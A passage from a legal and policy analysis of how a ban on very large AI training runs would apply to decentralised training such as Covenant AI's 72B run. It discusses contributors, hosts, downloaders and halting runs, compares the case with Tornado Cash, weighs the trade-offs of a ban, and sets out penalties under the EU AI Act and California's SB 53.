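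Some contributors would find it hard to plead ignorance. At the pace Lidin and colleagues report, a single server with eight B200s would perform 10²² FLOP in about 29 days. Such a server also costs several hundred thousand dollars, so its owner would know they had it. By Nvidia's figures, eight B200s have about as much computing power as 18 H100s, so each peer's server would exceed the draft's separate limit of 16 for undeclared chips. Prosecutors might prefer that charge because they could prove it by counting chips, without showing what the owner knew about the run. The charge would not work against future contributors with smaller machines, and Covenant AI is trying to lower its hardware requirements.

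American prosecutors would normally have to prove that a contributor knew the run was too large or deliberately avoided finding out. A Dutch court might convict someone who only suspected it but took the payments and carried on. That standard seems too harsh for someone who supplies a small share of a project that somebody else designed. Governments could instead publish a list of unapproved runs, as the US Treasury does with sanctioned addresses, and prosecute contributors who continued after a run was listed. The list would give contributors a simple way to obey the law and prosecutors better evidence of what contributors knew.

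The contributors' payments count against them more than using the mixer counts against its honest customers, because every contributor to a banned run helps produce the banned result, while an honest depositor mainly gets privacy for herself. But many contributors would have played a small part, and prosecutors would probably offer them leniency in exchange for evidence against the organiser.

### Hosts and downloaders

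Storing a trained model is not training, so a ban on training alone would not cover hosting the weights. The draft forbids states from helping with prohibited research by publishing it, but a court might not treat a file of numbers as research. To punish hosts, legislators would need to ban hosting explicitly, and under *Corley* an American court might well uphold such a ban.

Someone who knowingly supplied saved copies of the model during an illegal run would be keeping it going, unlike someone who hosted the model afterwards. In the Covenant run, newcomers needed a recent copy to start, and peers who fell out of step needed one to catch up. The peers also exchanged all their changes through storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company. Cloudflare would be in much the same position as the internet provider in *Cox*, because it sells the same storage to everyone and does not usually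 know what a customer's files are for. That would change if it defied a court order to close the accounts.

Downloaders have the strongest defence of anyone in the table. They did not take part in the training, and the draft would let people keep using models that already exist. Even adapting the weights would often be legal, because further training would need approval only above 10²² FLOP and would be banned outright only above 10²³. Covenant AI used about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to turn its model into a chatbot by training it on about 14.8 billion more tokens, which would not have needed approval.

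A legislature could make it a crime to possess the weights of an illegally trained model. That would give people a reason to delete their copies, but it would also threaten researchers who examine the model for dangerous abilities, and police could not realistically search every hard drive. Most prosecutions of downloaders would come too late to affect what the organiser had done.

### Stopping a run before it finishes

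Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, a training run depends on particular people who keep supplying electricity, chips and an internet connection, and it stops if they all switch off their machines. The draft would require a government that found a run above its limits to report and halt it. That requirement makes sense for training, but a government could not halt the pools.

This gives the authorities a chance to intervene that they never had with the mixer. Police could order the organiser to stop, seize the larger servers or ask a court to close the shared storage. An order to stop would also settle much of the argument about intent. An organiser who started another 20-minute round after receiving one could not claim that the software was beyond his control, because he could stop paying the peers, stop publishing the list of accepted changes and tell everyone to leave.

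Stopping a decentralised run would still be harder than shutting down a single data centre. Covenant AI designed its payments so that new peers would quickly replace those who left, and its system usually had more people submitting work than it could use. Anyone with a saved copy could try to continue the run with a new group. After the dispute, Steeves predicted that projects on Bittensor would soon run "headless", without the team that had been in charge. If a training run ever worked this way, the authorities would have to find its contributors one by one.

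The model's weights are even more like the pools, because nobody can withdraw every copy. Hugging Face could remove the original files, but other accounts on the site offer copies of the base model and of Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B-Chat*, the chatbot version. Covenant AI also published unfinished versions during the run, and the first outperformed the earlier decentralised models it was compared with. If a similar run were halted halfway, the public could be left with a useful model and enough material for someone else to continue.

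Governments would gain much more from stopping an illegal run early than from convicting people after it ended. Convicting a mixer's founders late can still discourage them from helping other thieves. After somebody has released a dangerous model, a long sentence for the organiser may deter others but cannot make the model less dangerous. This supports giving officials a quick way to get a court order more than it supports long prison terms for contributors.

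### What a ban would give up

Decentralised training also has benefits. Kryś and colleagues point out that it could give people outside the largest companies a share in building and owning AI, and so reduce the concentration of power in a few firms. They also think it could use data that people will not hand over to an AI company, such as private conversations or records from cars. The data's owners could train the model on their own computers and share only the changes to it. Countries could cooperate on a model in the same way without sending their citizens' data abroad.

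The main danger is that nobody may be able to turn off a decentralised AI system. Someone with the published weights of a very large model still needs expensive chips to run it at scale, and those chips are usually in data centres that a government can find. But Kryś and colleagues worry that a true peer-to-peer network could train or run a model with no obvious person or place for authorities to target. They don't claim that decentralised AI is bad overall, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the leading companies' AI and people develop good defences.

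Decentralised training was far behind the leading AI companies at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest completed decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models. But decentralised runs were growing about 20-fold each year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies. Epoch AI judged from the size of past volunteer projects and the Bitcoin network that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. It still did not expect decentralised training to catch up this decade, because it doubted that the networks could gather enough chips.

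A ban could apply to decentralised runs before they catch up with the leading models. A run 30 times as large as Covenant-72B would use about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 14 times the draft's upper limit. Anyone who shares Scher and colleagues' fear of superintelligence has good reason to worry about a run that size, particularly as better methods get more out of the same computation. Someone who thinks today's models are reasonably safe would see prison as an extraordinary punishment for helping to make a model that already looked dated when it was published.

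The benefits don't depend on anonymous contributors, however. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on computers spread across several continents while accepting only approved participants. A government could allow medium-sized runs if the organiser identified every contributor, declared the total in advance and could stop the run on request. Researchers, hospitals and small countries could then pool their computers, although people who wanted a network free of government control would lose what they care about most. The draft's requirement for inspectors at the training site would need to change, because few projects could afford to bring American and Chinese officials to 70 places.

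### Penalties in present AI law

Current laws are much milder than the imagined ban, and they mostly concern companies that release models. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and makes it available in Europe. The European Commission's guidance generally counts a model that can generate text as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Training Covenant-72B took more than that, but about 21 times less than the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

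A provider normally has to keep technical documentation, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from the documentation requirement, but not from the other two. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small open-source group the maximum fine would be €15 million, which could easily bankrupt it.

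Under the Commission's guidance, when several people or organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator. In a run like Covenant-72B, that would be the organiser, not the contributors. Someone who downloads a model and modifies it can become the provider of the modified version, but generally only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For Covenant-72B, that threshold would be about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, 25 times what Covenant AI used to make its chatbot.

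The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 210 times as many as Covenant-72B used. It targets catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, while smaller developers have lighter reporting duties.

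Under California's AI safety transparency law, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). A developer can be penalised for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. The state's attorney general enforces these penalties. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes a previous proposal that would have fined developers up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

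SB 53 has no general exemption for open-source developers, but few of them could reach its size threshold. A volunteer group that did would probably earn far less than $500 million a year, and the $1 million penalties apply only to developers that earn more than that. California's lawmakers had good reason to spare small companies from heavy paperwork, and they were writing a transparency law, not a ban. But while the developer of a small mixer can go to prison for five years, a volunteer group could train one of the largest models in the world and ignore its reporting duties without owing a penalty of this kind.
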